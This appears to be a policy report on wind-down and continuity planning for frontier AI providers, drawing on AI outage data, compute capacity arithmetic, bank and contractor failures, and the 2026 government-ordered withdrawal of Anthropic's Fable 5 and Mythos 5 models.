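Neither the FSB nor the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, calls a frontier AI provider critical today, though neither was looking at hospitals. The FSB thinks financial firms have so far made limited use of generative AI for critical functions, but that growing use could create critical dependencies. The BIS's *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* lists reliance on a few dominant suppliers of AI hardware and cloud services among the things to monitor.

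Switching can also go wrong when a replacement is available. Many companies already use gateways, a ready-made version of the switching layer in Wexcombe's plan. *ContinuityBench* (2026) describes how existing gateways pass on only the latest request if the failed provider held the sole copy of the conversation history. An agent halfway through a benefits claim might then ask the claimant for everything again or, worse, carry on without the missing information. Discharge letters wouldn't be affected, since each recording is a separate job. Customers can avoid the problem by storing the history themselves.

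### When providers go down together

Outages give some idea of whether a second provider would be available when a customer needed it. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, collected everything that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.ai posted on their status pages up to August 2024, covering eight services.

Services from the same company often failed together. When one of Anthropic's three services had an outage, each of the other two had a more than 80 per cent chance of having one the same day. About 72 per cent of Anthropic's incidents affected all three services, while only 8 per cent of OpenAI's affected all four of its services. Switching to another product from the same company would therefore often not have helped, particularly for Anthropic's customers.

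Chu and colleagues saw no correlation between outages at different companies and suggested using one company's service as a backup for another's, but their counts give a little reason for doubt. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had outages on 29 days, and ChatGPT also had one on seven of those days, or 24 per cent. ChatGPT had outages on only about 11 per cent of all the days studied, so chance alone would have produced about three shared days. Seven shared days are too few to prove much, and both companies' services fail more often on weekdays, which would produce some overlap without any common cause. Two outages on the same day may also be hours apart.

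A much clearer case came on the morning of 3 September 2026, when Claude and Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, began failing within minutes of each other and ChatGPT followed a little over an hour later. In *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, Ticong (2026) compared the companies' own timelines and found that all three services had problems at once for 93 minutes. Google confirmed no general outage of Gemini, so a customer whose second supplier was Google would probably have been fine.

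That 93-minute overlap is far longer than chance would usually produce. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives the companies' published figures for the 90 days to early September. ChatGPT was available 99.64 per cent of the time and Claude's website 99.4 per cent, or about 8 and 13 hours of downtime. If the two failed independently, they would have been down together for about three minutes, which is 0.36 per cent of Claude's 13 hours. The actual overlap was about thirty times that. Status pages may count a partial outage at only 30 per cent of its length, but even then the overlap would count as 28 minutes, about ten times what chance predicts. It was only one morning, though, and a rare coincidence can't be ruled out.

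Nobody has established a common cause. OpenAI blamed a routing error, while SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic is one of SpaceX's tenants and had agreed to rent all the computing power at its Colossus 1 data centre, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*. That would explain why Claude and Grok failed together, but neither company has confirmed the link. Some users guessed that people locked out of both then overwhelmed ChatGPT. This fits the order of events, but OpenAI didn't mention a surge in its explanation. Many press reports blamed a Microsoft data-centre region, but Notebookcheck found no matching entry in Microsoft's public incident history.

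The outage matters for wind-down plans mainly because rival providers rent from the same few cloud companies, and now from one another, and all need chips from a very small number of makers. The FSB regards specialised chips as the most concentrated part of the supply chain, and cloud services as concentrated too. Providers that use the same cloud company don't necessarily share every fault, because a cloud has many separate sites. Anthropic and Character.ai both used Google's cloud in the period Chu and colleagues studied, and they never had an outage on the same day. Sharing a single building or network is a bigger risk.

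*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) used Microsoft's incident records and found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in the company's language-model services. If the same holds at other providers, the parts they are most likely to share are also the parts most likely to break.

Many products can also depend on one model. Cursor, a coding tool that uses models from several companies, went down on 3 September because Claude and Grok had both failed. Its customers may have thought that its several suppliers gave them a backup. Customers can rarely check whether suppliers share a data centre, because providers don't say which data centre runs which model. A regulator that required providers to list their data centres in a wind-down plan could tell a hospital whether its two suppliers shared one.

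Outage records understate the load that a provider's permanent closure would put on its rivals. ChatGPT's 70 outages in the study by Chu and colleagues averaged about 74 minutes, and most users could wait for service to return. After a closure, everyone would look for a new provider in the same week.

### Whether rivals would have room

If a provider that carries 30 per cent of the world's demand for AI models stops, its rivals must immediately do about 43 per cent more work (30/70) to serve all its customers. The extra load rises faster than the failed provider's share of the market. Rivals would need to do about 11 per cent more work if that share were 10 per cent, and double their output if it were 50 per cent.

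Rivals can meet some of this from chips that were standing idle. How much depends on how busy they were.

| How busy the rivals' chips were | Spare capacity, as a share of total demand | Share of the failed provider's work they could take |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | All of it |
| 80% | 17.5% | 58% |
| 90% | 7.8% | 26% |
| 100% | None | None |

Rivals can absorb all of the failed provider's demand only if they were using no more than 70 per cent of their chips, which is 100 minus its 30 per cent share. Few companies would want to leave 30 per cent of their expensive chips idle. Demand also varies through the day, so rivals might cope at night but run short at eleven in the morning, when the hospital dictates most of its letters.

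Outsiders don't know how much spare computing capacity the big providers keep, but one OpenAI incident is a small sign that it may be limited. On 4 March, an internal scheduling system carried out a large batch of queued changes at once, which temporarily reduced the capacity available to OpenAI's models and caused errors and delays for about 30 minutes (OpenAI, 2026). The company evidently couldn't cover the loss immediately from idle machines, though it didn't publish the size of the loss. Anthropic's decision to rent a competitor's entire data centre also suggests that computing power was hard to find.

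When computing power is scarce, providers ration it. They can slow everyone's answers, lower usage limits, raise prices or serve their largest customers first. Each of these is bad for a hospital that has just opened an account. If the largest customers came first, an advertising agency with a bigger contract would be served before a hospital that needed letters for its patients. Higher prices wouldn't necessarily fix this, because the patients who need the letters aren't the ones paying. Rejecting requests can also make the shortage worse, since much software automatically tries again.

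New chips take months to buy and install, so the failed provider's own machines are important for restoring service. After a financial failure, the cloud company could lease them to a rival, which would have to set up its own model on them. After a forced withdrawal, the provider could run an older model on the same machines, if that model is safe. A fire or power failure at a shared data centre is worse, because the model and the chips become unavailable together and a rival may lose part of its capacity too.

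Rivals would need much less spare capacity if they gave priority to a failed provider's critical users. In Wexcombe's plan, critical uses took 6 per cent of the company's computing power. If the same were true of the provider with 30 per cent of demand, its critical work would be 1.8 per cent of total demand, and rivals could absorb it by doing 2.6 per cent more work. Rivals whose chips were 90 per cent busy would have more than four times the room they needed. Even rivals with no spare capacity could manage by postponing about one job in forty, such as overnight analysis that isn't urgent.

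The 6 per cent is invented, but with rivals 90 per cent busy, priority would still work if critical users made up as much as a quarter of the failed provider's load. The greater danger is that many customers will claim to be critical once the label puts them at the front of the queue. If claims rose to 40 per cent of the failed provider's work, they would come to 12 per cent of total demand. The rivals would have room for only 7.8 per cent, so the hospital would again have to compete with the advertising agency for capacity.

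A regulator could keep the list short by asking customers for the results of a drill like the one in Wexcombe's plan. Only customers that couldn't get through a working day without the model would have a claim to priority, and they would also have a reason to fix the problem before the next drill. The rivals would also have to agree beforehand to hold back their own customers' less urgent work, and they have little reason to do that for a competitor's hospital customers unless a rule requires it or they are paid.

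## Have wind-down plans worked for banks and other critical suppliers?

Large American banks have filed living wills since 2012, but few have failed in that time, so most of the evidence on whether such plans work comes from the spring of 2023. Three American banks, each with more than $100 billion of assets, collapsed between March and May. In the same period the Swiss government arranged the rescue of Credit Suisse, one of about thirty banks that regulators treat as important to the global financial system. The authorities improvised a good deal, though some of their earlier preparation helped.

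### Three American banks

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) filed its first living will with the FDIC in December 2022 and failed on 10 March 2023, before FDIC staff had finished their review, which takes about four months. *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024), by the FDIC's Office of Inspector General, reports that the plan named no likely buyers and gave no detail on crisis communication or on how much cash the bank would need. The FDIC division that handles failed banks got access to the plan on 9 March, the day before SVB failed. Signature Bank, which failed on 12 March, had no plan because its first was due in June.

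The FDIC suspended the filing requirement in November 2018 while it reconsidered the rules, and reinstated it for banks of this size in January 2021. The inspector general estimates that without the pause both banks would have filed years earlier, SVB in 2019 and Signature in 2021. The two failures are weak evidence against living wills, since one bank had only a first draft and the other had nothing.

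The FDIC had also expected much more time. In its model timeline, the last stage before a failure, when staff prepare a bridge bank and work out the cheapest solution, lasts up to 90 days. The FDIC got one day for SVB, two for Signature and four for First Republic, the third bank to fail. An AI provider's cash may run down over months. Wexcombe's plan includes a confidential warning when 120 days of cash are left, but that time could shrink to a few days if the news leaked and customers cancelled.

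Some preparation did help. The FDIC had template documents for creating a bridge bank and a standing programme for finding executives, so it quickly set up two bridge banks and put chief executives in place. It also offered retention packages to thousands of employees. The agency had done most of this preparation itself, with little help from what the banks had filed. An authority for AI providers could do similar preparation once and use it for whichever company failed first.

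The bridge banks were expensive to run. The FDIC took 16 days to find a buyer for SVB and eight to find one for Signature, and depositors kept leaving in the meantime. Hill (2025), in *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures*, compares a bridge bank to a "melting ice cube" and would rather sell a failed bank over the weekend. The three failures left the FDIC with $273 billion of Federal Reserve loans, which took nearly nine months to repay and cost about $1 billion in penalty interest alone.

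A bridge company for an AI provider would probably lose value too, as customers and engineers left for rivals. But each customer who leaves reduces computing costs as well as income, so losing customers would do less harm to a service that loses money on each one.

First Republic had filed the third version of its plan, and the FDIC sold the bank to JPMorgan Chase on the day it closed. FDIC officials told the inspector general that SVB's plan was less mature because it hadn't been through several rounds of review, and that this made the bank harder to resolve. The contrast fits the idea that plans improve with revision, but buyers also had far longer to study First Republic than SVB, because First Republic had been losing deposits since 10 March, seven weeks before it closed.

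The government also protected deposits above the insurance limit at SVB and Signature because it feared runs on similar banks. It did not protect shareholders or unsecured lenders. Nor did it use its Dodd-Frank powers to take over a parent company. American Banker's *The FDIC's resolution plan for failed megabanks is an empty promise*, an opinion article, attributes this partly to the zero balance in the fund behind those powers, which meant the FDIC would have had to borrow from the Treasury and explain the borrowing to taxpayers.

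On Friday 10 March, the Bank of England announced that SVB's UK arm would go into insolvency, the usual treatment for a bank of its size. Insolvency would have meant paying insured depositors first and leaving technology companies to wait for the rest of their cash, so the Bank changed course as soon as it had a buyer. By Monday morning it had sold the business to HSBC for £1.

### A plan that was ready and went unused

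Credit Suisse had done far more preparation than SVB. Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023) reports that the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, had given the bank full marks for resolution planning only months before the rescue.

The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) describes the bail-in that FINMA, the Swiss regulator, had ready for Credit Suisse on the weekend of 18 and 19 March 2023. FINMA would have wiped out the shareholders, converted more than 50 billion Swiss francs of debt into new shares and appointed new managers. The bank would have reopened on Monday with capital equal to about 44 per cent of its risk-weighted assets (its loans and investments, weighted by risk), several times what regulators require. Foreign regulators had near-final documents by Saturday morning and were ready to support the plan.

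On Sunday the authorities arranged a sale to UBS, the other big Swiss bank. The government used an emergency decree to stop both banks' shareholders from voting on the deal. It promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses after UBS had borne the first 5 billion, and the central bank offered up to 200 billion francs in loans. Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares worth 3 billion francs, while holders of 16 billion francs of its riskiest bonds lost everything. A bail-in would have left the shareholders with nothing too. UBS gave up the guarantee that August without having used it.

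The Swiss authorities doubted that a bail-in would solve the problem, because Credit Suisse's clients had lost confidence in it. In September 2022 the bank had 1.8 times the liquid assets the rules required, yet in October clients withdrew up to 15 billion francs a day. More capital might not have brought them back, but they already trusted UBS. The authorities also worried about how markets would react when bondholders lost their money, and it was unclear whether converting bonds into shares complied with American securities law. Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, said the law allowed a wind-up but the economic damage would have been considerable, according to BusinessLive's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023).

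Switzerland also had an emergency plan, which would have kept the essential Swiss services running in a separate subsidiary. Homburger's *Deep Dive Parent Bank Resolution Planning* (2025) explains that using it would probably have bankrupted the parent bank. Wexcombe's plan would similarly keep 140 critical uses running and close everything else. Closing an AI provider's less important services would probably do less damage than the bankruptcy of a global bank, because most of those customers would lose only a convenience. But an orderly closure would still upset 20,000 organisations, and the government could avoid upsetting anyone that weekend by subsidising a sale instead.

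The regulators defend the planning by saying it gave them a choice. Swissinfo reported that Urban Angehrn, who ran FINMA, said the authorities had options that hadn't existed ten years earlier. The Financial Stability Board concluded that its framework was sound, because the bail-in could have gone ahead if the merger talks had failed. The board was judging its own standard, though FINMA also said the bail-in would have gone ahead that Sunday. But the government's Expert Group on Banking Stability thought the rescue raised questions about whether the Swiss rules for large banks were viable.

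Both views are reasonable. A working alternative probably helped the Swiss authorities negotiate with UBS, since they could have walked away. But they ended up using emergency powers to arrange a sale of the whole of Credit Suisse, an option they had never actively planned for in resolution because the bank was so large and complex. An AI plan that describes only one option might likewise leave out the one that is eventually used, so it should cover a sale, a bridge company and a closure, with the information each would need.

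### What the plans changed before a failure

Living wills can also do some good even if no one uses them. Years of planning had made Credit Suisse simplify its legal structure and learn to value itself quickly. It could produce mid-month accounts within five working days, and FINMA cut the time it needed to prepare a resolution to five days, from between seven and ten. In the United States, the agencies had found weaknesses in how four banks' 2023 plans dealt with derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. All four banks had fixed the weaknesses by the next round of plans, according to regreport.info's *Fed, FDIC say no shortcomings found in biggest banks’ 2025 resolution plans* (2026).

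Investors also seem to have responded to living wills. Cetorelli and Traina (2018), in *Resolving "Too Big to Fail"*, compared banks that had to file them with comparison groups built from other firms. They found that the requirement raised a bank's yearly cost of capital by 0.22 percentage points, and by more for the most important banks. The cost of deposits, which the government insures, did not rise. They concluded that investors had become less confident of a rescue, and estimated that banks lost a subsidy worth about $42 billion a year as a result.

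That is the best evidence for the argument that a workable plan makes a no-bailout promise believable. But it measures what investors expected, and the effect of the plans is hard to isolate because other post-crisis rules arrived at about the same time. Then, in 2023, governments intervened in both the United States and Europe.

The most recent results are hard to interpret. In May 2026, regulators' feedback letters cleared the eight largest US banks and 56 foreign ones. Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks and sits on the FDIC's board, abstained from the vote to release the letters. ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish ‘living will’ feedback* (2026) quotes his reason: "I am skeptical that there is much incremental value in this exercise." He also objected that regulators had turned informal guidance into binding rules without asking for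 comment.

The clean results may mean that the banks' plans have improved or that regulators now grade more leniently. Moore & Van Allen's *A lighter supervisory touch but not a lower bar* calls the results a marked departure from past practice and mentions reduced supervisory resources. Either way, Credit Suisse's full marks are a reason not to rely heavily on good grades.

The rules for individual banks have alternately tightened and loosened. After the 2023 failures the FDIC expanded them, and its *Resolution Plans Required for Insured Depository Institutions* (2024) required full plans from banks with at least $100 billion of assets. In April 2025 the agency waived parts of that rule, including the requirement to plan around a bridge bank. Its June 2026 proposal would go further and put every covered bank on a three-year cycle, according to KPMG's *Resolution submissions FDIC proposal*.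 Comments closed on 31 August, and the FDIC appears not to have finished the rule. For now it is not changing the group-level plans under the Dodd-Frank Act, although Hill has said he wants to reconsider parts of them with the Federal Reserve.

Hill argues that a printed list of key employees is less useful than the ability to produce a correct list on the day the bank fails. The same applies to Wexcombe's list of 140 critical uses, which would change every month, so a regulator should ask for it without warning and see how long the provider takes to produce it.

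Banks with resolution filings due in late 2026 or 2027 don't have to submit them while the FDIC completes the rule, according to National Mortgage News' *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees*. The FDIC's 2018 suspension of filings began in the same way, and it left the agency without a plan for Signature Bank.

In October 2026 the FDIC's board also proposed dropping a rule that makes 31 large banks maintain systems for calculating how much of each customer's money the government insures. Gayed (2026) says the savings would be small in an investment newsletter, *The FDIC Is Taking Back a Job It Handed 31 Big Banks*. The proposal would be safe only if the FDIC could do that calculation itself at short notice from a failed bank's records.

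### Contractors and energy companies

Carillion, a British construction and services company, cleaned hospitals, cooked school meals and maintained prisons under more than 400 public contracts. It went into liquidation in January 2018 because it didn't have enough cash to pay for a more gradual procedure. The government gave the liquidator money to keep paying staff and suppliers, so most of the services continued while officials found new contractors. The National Audit Office (2018) estimated in *Investigation into the government's handling of the collapse of Carillion* that the collapse would cost taxpayers £148 million.

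Carillion's services such as cleaning were fairly easy to move because the same cleaners could work for a new employer the next day. Carillion was also building two large hospitals, and work on both stopped, so they opened years late. An AI provider's model is harder to move than a cleaning service because it needs specialised staff and machines to run, but easier than a half-built hospital because it is already built.

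Britain responded in 2019 with a requirement much like a living will, under which companies that run critical public services must give the government resolution planning information. Broadly, this means a list of their public contracts, an explanation of how the companies in the group depend on one another, and the details a new contractor would need to take over. The requirement is narrower than a bank's plan, since it exists mainly to let officials find the contracts and transfer them. The newer rules for critical suppliers to banks, which the Bank of England and two financial regulators enforce, go further in some ways but cover only finance.

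No later failure has clearly tested the requirement. Interserve, another large contractor, collapsed in March 2019, weeks after the government published the new policy. Its lenders took over the business immediately under a deal they had already prepared, so public services continued. ISG, a construction company, failed in September 2024, and work stopped on government sites, including prisons. It isn't clear how much planning information ISG had provided, and a list of contracts wouldn't have kept the builders on site without money to pay them.

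British energy suppliers provide many more cases. When wholesale gas prices rose in 2021, nearly thirty household suppliers failed within about a year. The regulator, Ofgem, can appoint a "supplier of last resort", which takes over a failed company's customers within days and usually honours their credit balances. Customers don't have to apply, and their gas and electricity stay on. Ofgem moved about 2.4 million customers this way.

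The transfers worked well for customers, but they were expensive. The new suppliers had to buy extra energy at crisis prices and sell it under a price cap, so Ofgem let them recover the loss from everyone's bills. The National Audit Office (2022), in *The energy supplier market*, reported a cost of £2.7 billion, more than £1,100 for each customer moved or about £94 for every household. Rivals that took over a failed AI provider's customers during a chip shortage could face similar losses, and no levy exists to repay them.

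Ofgem's method did not work for the largest failure, Bulb, which had about 1.6 million customers, too many for a rival to take on overnight at those prices. The government put the company into special administration in November 2021, lent it money to buy energy, and sold its customers to Octopus Energy about a year later. Bulb kept operating with its own staff and systems in the meantime, which made this the closest British precedent for a bridge company outside banking.

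### Two intermediaries without a plan

Synapse connected financial apps to banks. People opened accounts through apps such as Yotta, the money went into pooled accounts at several partner banks, and Synapse kept the ledger of how much belonged to each person. It filed for Chapter 11 in April 2024, and a planned sale soon fell through. In May, one of the banks froze accounts after it lost access to Synapse's systems. More than 100,000 people couldn't access about $265 million of their money.

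Synapse's partner banks held customers' money but couldn't tell whose it was. The court's trustee compared records and found that the ledgers showed $65 million to $96 million more owed to customers than the banks held. Synapse had no cash left to pay for the forensic accounting needed to trace the shortfall. Deposit insurance didn't help because no bank had failed. In September 2024 the FDIC proposed that banks keep their own up-to-date records of who owns the money in such pooled accounts.

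A hospital that buys dictation through a small software company is in much the same position. If the software company failed, the AI model would still work, but the model provider couldn't reconnect the company's hospital customers without a copy of its customer list, settings and permissions. A wind-down rule that covered only frontier providers would not address this problem.

Parker, a corporate card company, entered Chapter 7 bankruptcy in 2026. According to the law firm BFKN, its cards apparently stopped working almost overnight. The banks behind the cards were still open but had to clean up the operations and deal with a public crisis. The choice of bankruptcy procedure mattered, since Character.ai stayed online under Chapter 11.

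BFKN thinks such failures often have warning signs, such as a collapsed takeover, a sudden change of leadership or a stalled fundraising round. It advises banks to watch for these signs, write their own transition plan in case the partner never finishes one, rehearse a sudden stop and keep customer notices ready. Banks that support the same company may need a joint plan so that customers don't receive conflicting messages. Cloud companies and firms that resell an AI model could adopt most of this advice without waiting for legislation.

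### What the smooth transfers had in common

| Failure | Who took over | Records | Money for the interim | Power to compel | What customers experienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVB | First Citizens, after a bridge bank | Good enough to move every deposit | Federal Reserve loans | The FDIC took over the bank | A weekend without access |
| Credit Suisse | UBS | Up-to-date valuations | Central bank loans and a state guarantee | Emergency decree | Little change |
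| Carillion's services | New contractors, over several months | Patchy | The Treasury | A court-appointed liquidator | Little change in most places |
| Small energy suppliers | A supplier chosen by Ofgem | Customer accounts and meter readings | A levy on all bills | Licence conditions | A new company on the bill |
| Synapse | Nobody | Ledgers that didn't match | Almost none | A trustee with little authority over the banks | Months without their money |

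Five cases are too few to rank these features, but in every row where customers did well, money came from outside the failed company. Carillion had no living will and patchy records, and its services continued because the government paid the wages. Good records seem to matter most for dividing a shared pool, as in Synapse's case. A filing requirement could give an authority the records and perhaps a list of possible buyers. It would produce money only if the provider also had to set some aside, as in Wexcombe's plan.

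In the successful cases, the new provider supplied customers with the same thing as the old one, an advantage the hospital group wouldn't have. A deposit is worth the same at First Citizens as it was at SVB, and a household's gas arrives through the same pipe whichever company supplies it, so Ofgem could move people to another supplier without asking them to change anything. A regulator could assign the hospital group to a rival model over a weekend, but somebody would still have to check that the new model doesn't mistake one medicine for another.

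## Can a model be withdrawn quickly without stranding its users?

On the evening of Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer, less than five hours after receiving an order from the US government. This is the clearest example so far of a forced withdrawal. Few customers seem to have suffered badly, but the models had been on sale for only three days, so hardly anyone had had time to depend on them.

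### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same model underneath, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but Fable 5 came with strong safeguards for general use. The most important were classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to approved organisations in the Project Glasswing programme, which use it to find weaknesses in software before attackers do.

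Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials.

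The two sides describe that Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable 5. A person at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not explain the threat. The formal order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m.

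Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model. This covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, because American export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to a technology as exporting it. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), citing a copy of the letter seen by Reuters, reports that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or similar countries would get hold of the models. Anthropic complained that he gave no specific details of the concern.

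American users lost the models too, although the order didn't mention them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and Lutnick had warned of criminal and civil penalties, so the company cut off everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the decision that evening. Anthropic's other models all stayed available, including Opus 4.8, its previous flagship.

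The programmer Simon Willison recorded the withdrawal with a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute (Willison, 2026). The model answered just before 9:58 p.m. Eastern time. A minute later, the script got an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8 instead. That was 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived and about nine hours after the government's call.

### How the models came back

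Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by the Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. Ten days later, Lutnick allowed a list of named organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), and Lutnick kept the right to change it at any time (Axios, 2026, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). Fable 5 remained unavailable.

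The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day and to the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft later. A hospital that bought the model through one of those cloud companies would therefore have waited longer than one that bought it directly from Anthropic.

Anthropic had changed very little to get the controls lifted. It trained a new classifier to block the technique Amazon had found, and it succeeds in more than 99 per cent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. But the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

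Whether the withdrawal was necessary is still in dispute. Anthropic tested several weaker models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response was disproportionate. An administration official replied that other models are not as dangerous as Mythos. Someone familiar with the government's thinking said it would not have issued the order if Anthropic had taken the report seriously.

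If Opus 4.8 could do the same thing, as Anthropic argued in its defence, then customers had switched to a model with the same weakness. That is a problem for anyone planning a fallback, because a stricter official might have withdrawn both models, leaving no alternative to recommend in the error message.

No other department formally reviewed the order before Lutnick sent it. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress the law didn't require such a review. In a review, the health or energy departments could at least have asked who was using the models and for what.

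### What the customers did

The documented effects on named customers are mostly abandoned plans. A medical AI group at Ashoka University in India had planned to test Fable 5 on its own set of medical questions, but went back to Opus 4.8 instead. Its leader, Suvrankar Datta, said everything had stopped, according to Mint's *Indian AI startups confront new risks after Anthropic pulls Fable 5*. Aryan Grover, who runs a legal software start-up, worried that American competitors would get the model back first.

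Legion LegalTech, an American customer that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government to have the order cancelled, arguing, among other things, that Lutnick had exceeded his legal powers (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The models were back less than three weeks after the order, so even a customer with a good case would have needed an alternative in the meantime.

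The most serious claim came from Alistair Carns, a British MP, who posted on the evening of the shutdown that British hospitals had been piloting the model (quoted in CXM, 2026). He named no hospital, and pilots normally run alongside the existing system, so a hospital that loses one can carry on as before.

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026) gives some idea of where the work went. It counted the tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) sent to each company's models through OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies.

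| Week in June 2026 | All traffic, trillion tokens | Anthropic's share | GLM-5.2's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8, before the launch | 24 | 19.1% | 0% |
| 9–15, launch and shutdown | 29 | 20.7% | 0% |
| 16–22 | 32 | 17.7% | 4.7% |
| 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 6.7% |

Within days of the shutdown, the Beijing company Zhipu released GLM-5.2, a freely published model, at about a tenth of Fable 5's price. According to the analysis, GLM-5.2 took most of the share Anthropic lost. Some developers probably did switch because of the shutdown, but a cheap new model would have attracted users anyway. By then an older version, GLM-5.1, was already handling about 63 billion tokens a day, nearly 2 per cent of the traffic in the first week. The shares above do not include GLM-5.1.

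The same figures suggest that most of Anthropic's customers on OpenRouter stayed with the company. In the first week, before the launch, its full range of models processed about 4.6 trillion tokens, 19.1 per cent of the traffic. In the last week of June, with Fable 5 still off, its remaining models processed 5.6 trillion, about a fifth more. Anthropic evidently had the machines to run them at that volume.

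OpenRouter's customers are a poor guide to how easily hospitals could switch models, though, because they are developers who chose a service built for changing models and can often switch by editing one line of a program. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, found businesses around the world reconsidering their dependence on American models, but reconsidering is much easier than moving a system that doctors already use to a new model.

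### What three days of use can show

Forrester's *Total Recall* and Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* both say the short time on sale limited the damage. Most large companies had not gone beyond testing. Indian firms had only just begun experimenting, according to Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence*. A hospital that needs ten days to connect and test a new model could not have come to rely on Fable 5 by 12 June, even if it had started on launch day.

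The lack of reported disasters is therefore weak evidence that forced withdrawals are harmless. Withdrawing Opus 4.8 would have been a better test, because customers had built it into products and it was the fallback for Fable 5, but nobody has had to withdraw it.

Some users may have come to depend on the model without choosing it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns about software that moves automatically to a company's latest model. If the hospital's dictation supplier had set up its product that way, Fable 5 could have started writing the letters on the Tuesday and stopped on the Friday night, and nobody at the hospital would have known which model was involved. A hospital can prevent this by having the supplier stay on one version and change it only after a test.

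The shutdown shows fairly well that a provider can remove a model from all its services within hours of deciding to, and that an older model from the same company can take over a lot of ordinary work. Spending after the model's return is consistent with the second point. 24 Kanal's *Користувачі масово відмовляються від найкращих продуктів Anthropic на користь дешевих аналогів* reports figures from the payments company Ramp, which looked at 70,000 American companies and found that Fable 5 levelled off at 11 per cent of their spending on Anthropic's tools. Most of these companies apparently didn't need the best model for most tasks, or didn't think it worth the price.

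Specialised users had fewer alternatives. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to defend their systems wanted an ability that Anthropic's other models lacked or blocked, and Axios reported that losing the model had hampered the cyber defences of American allies. These organisations couldn't easily move to an equally new rival either. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in the same weeks the government asked OpenAI to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

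### Withdrawals with more warning

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic gives a better idea of how long an organisation takes to give up a model it has built into its work. The two fell out over a contract in early 2026 because the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Herrera and Nolan, the administration told all federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The label also barred defence contractors from using the models on Pentagon work.

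Even then, the Pentagon allowed up to six months for the phase-out, with possible exceptions for essential military work that had no alternative. It had called Anthropic a security risk and had far more money and engineers than any hospital, but it still thought it might need that long to leave. In March a federal judge blocked much of the action while Anthropic's lawsuit continued.

OpenAI's closure of Sora, its video generator, was a commercial decision. The company announced it in March 2026 and gave users of the app about a month, while developers who had built Sora into their own products got about six. OpenAI offered no successor, so anyone who still wanted to generate video had to switch to a rival. This inconvenienced film-makers and advertisers, but it was much less serious than a delay to hospital discharge letters would be.

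Ordinary retirements are easier for customers because the provider usually has a newer model ready. Anthropic's normal policy is to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. A hospital that needs ten days to test a replacement has ample time if whoever receives the notice knows that the dictation software depends on the model.

A supplier can also cut off one customer and keep serving the rest. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI said it intended to end access to its models for the coding tool Cursor, which SpaceX had bought, and proposed 12 November, 76 days later, as the date. Cursor's users stood to lose some choice of models but not the tool, since its other suppliers would remain.

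| Withdrawal | Who decided | Notice | Fallback | Harm reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department; Anthropic extended it to all users | A 90-minute demand, then under five hours from order to cut-off | Opus 4.8 and rivals for most work; little for specialist cyber defence | Abandoned plans, a lawsuit, weaker cyber defence for some allies |
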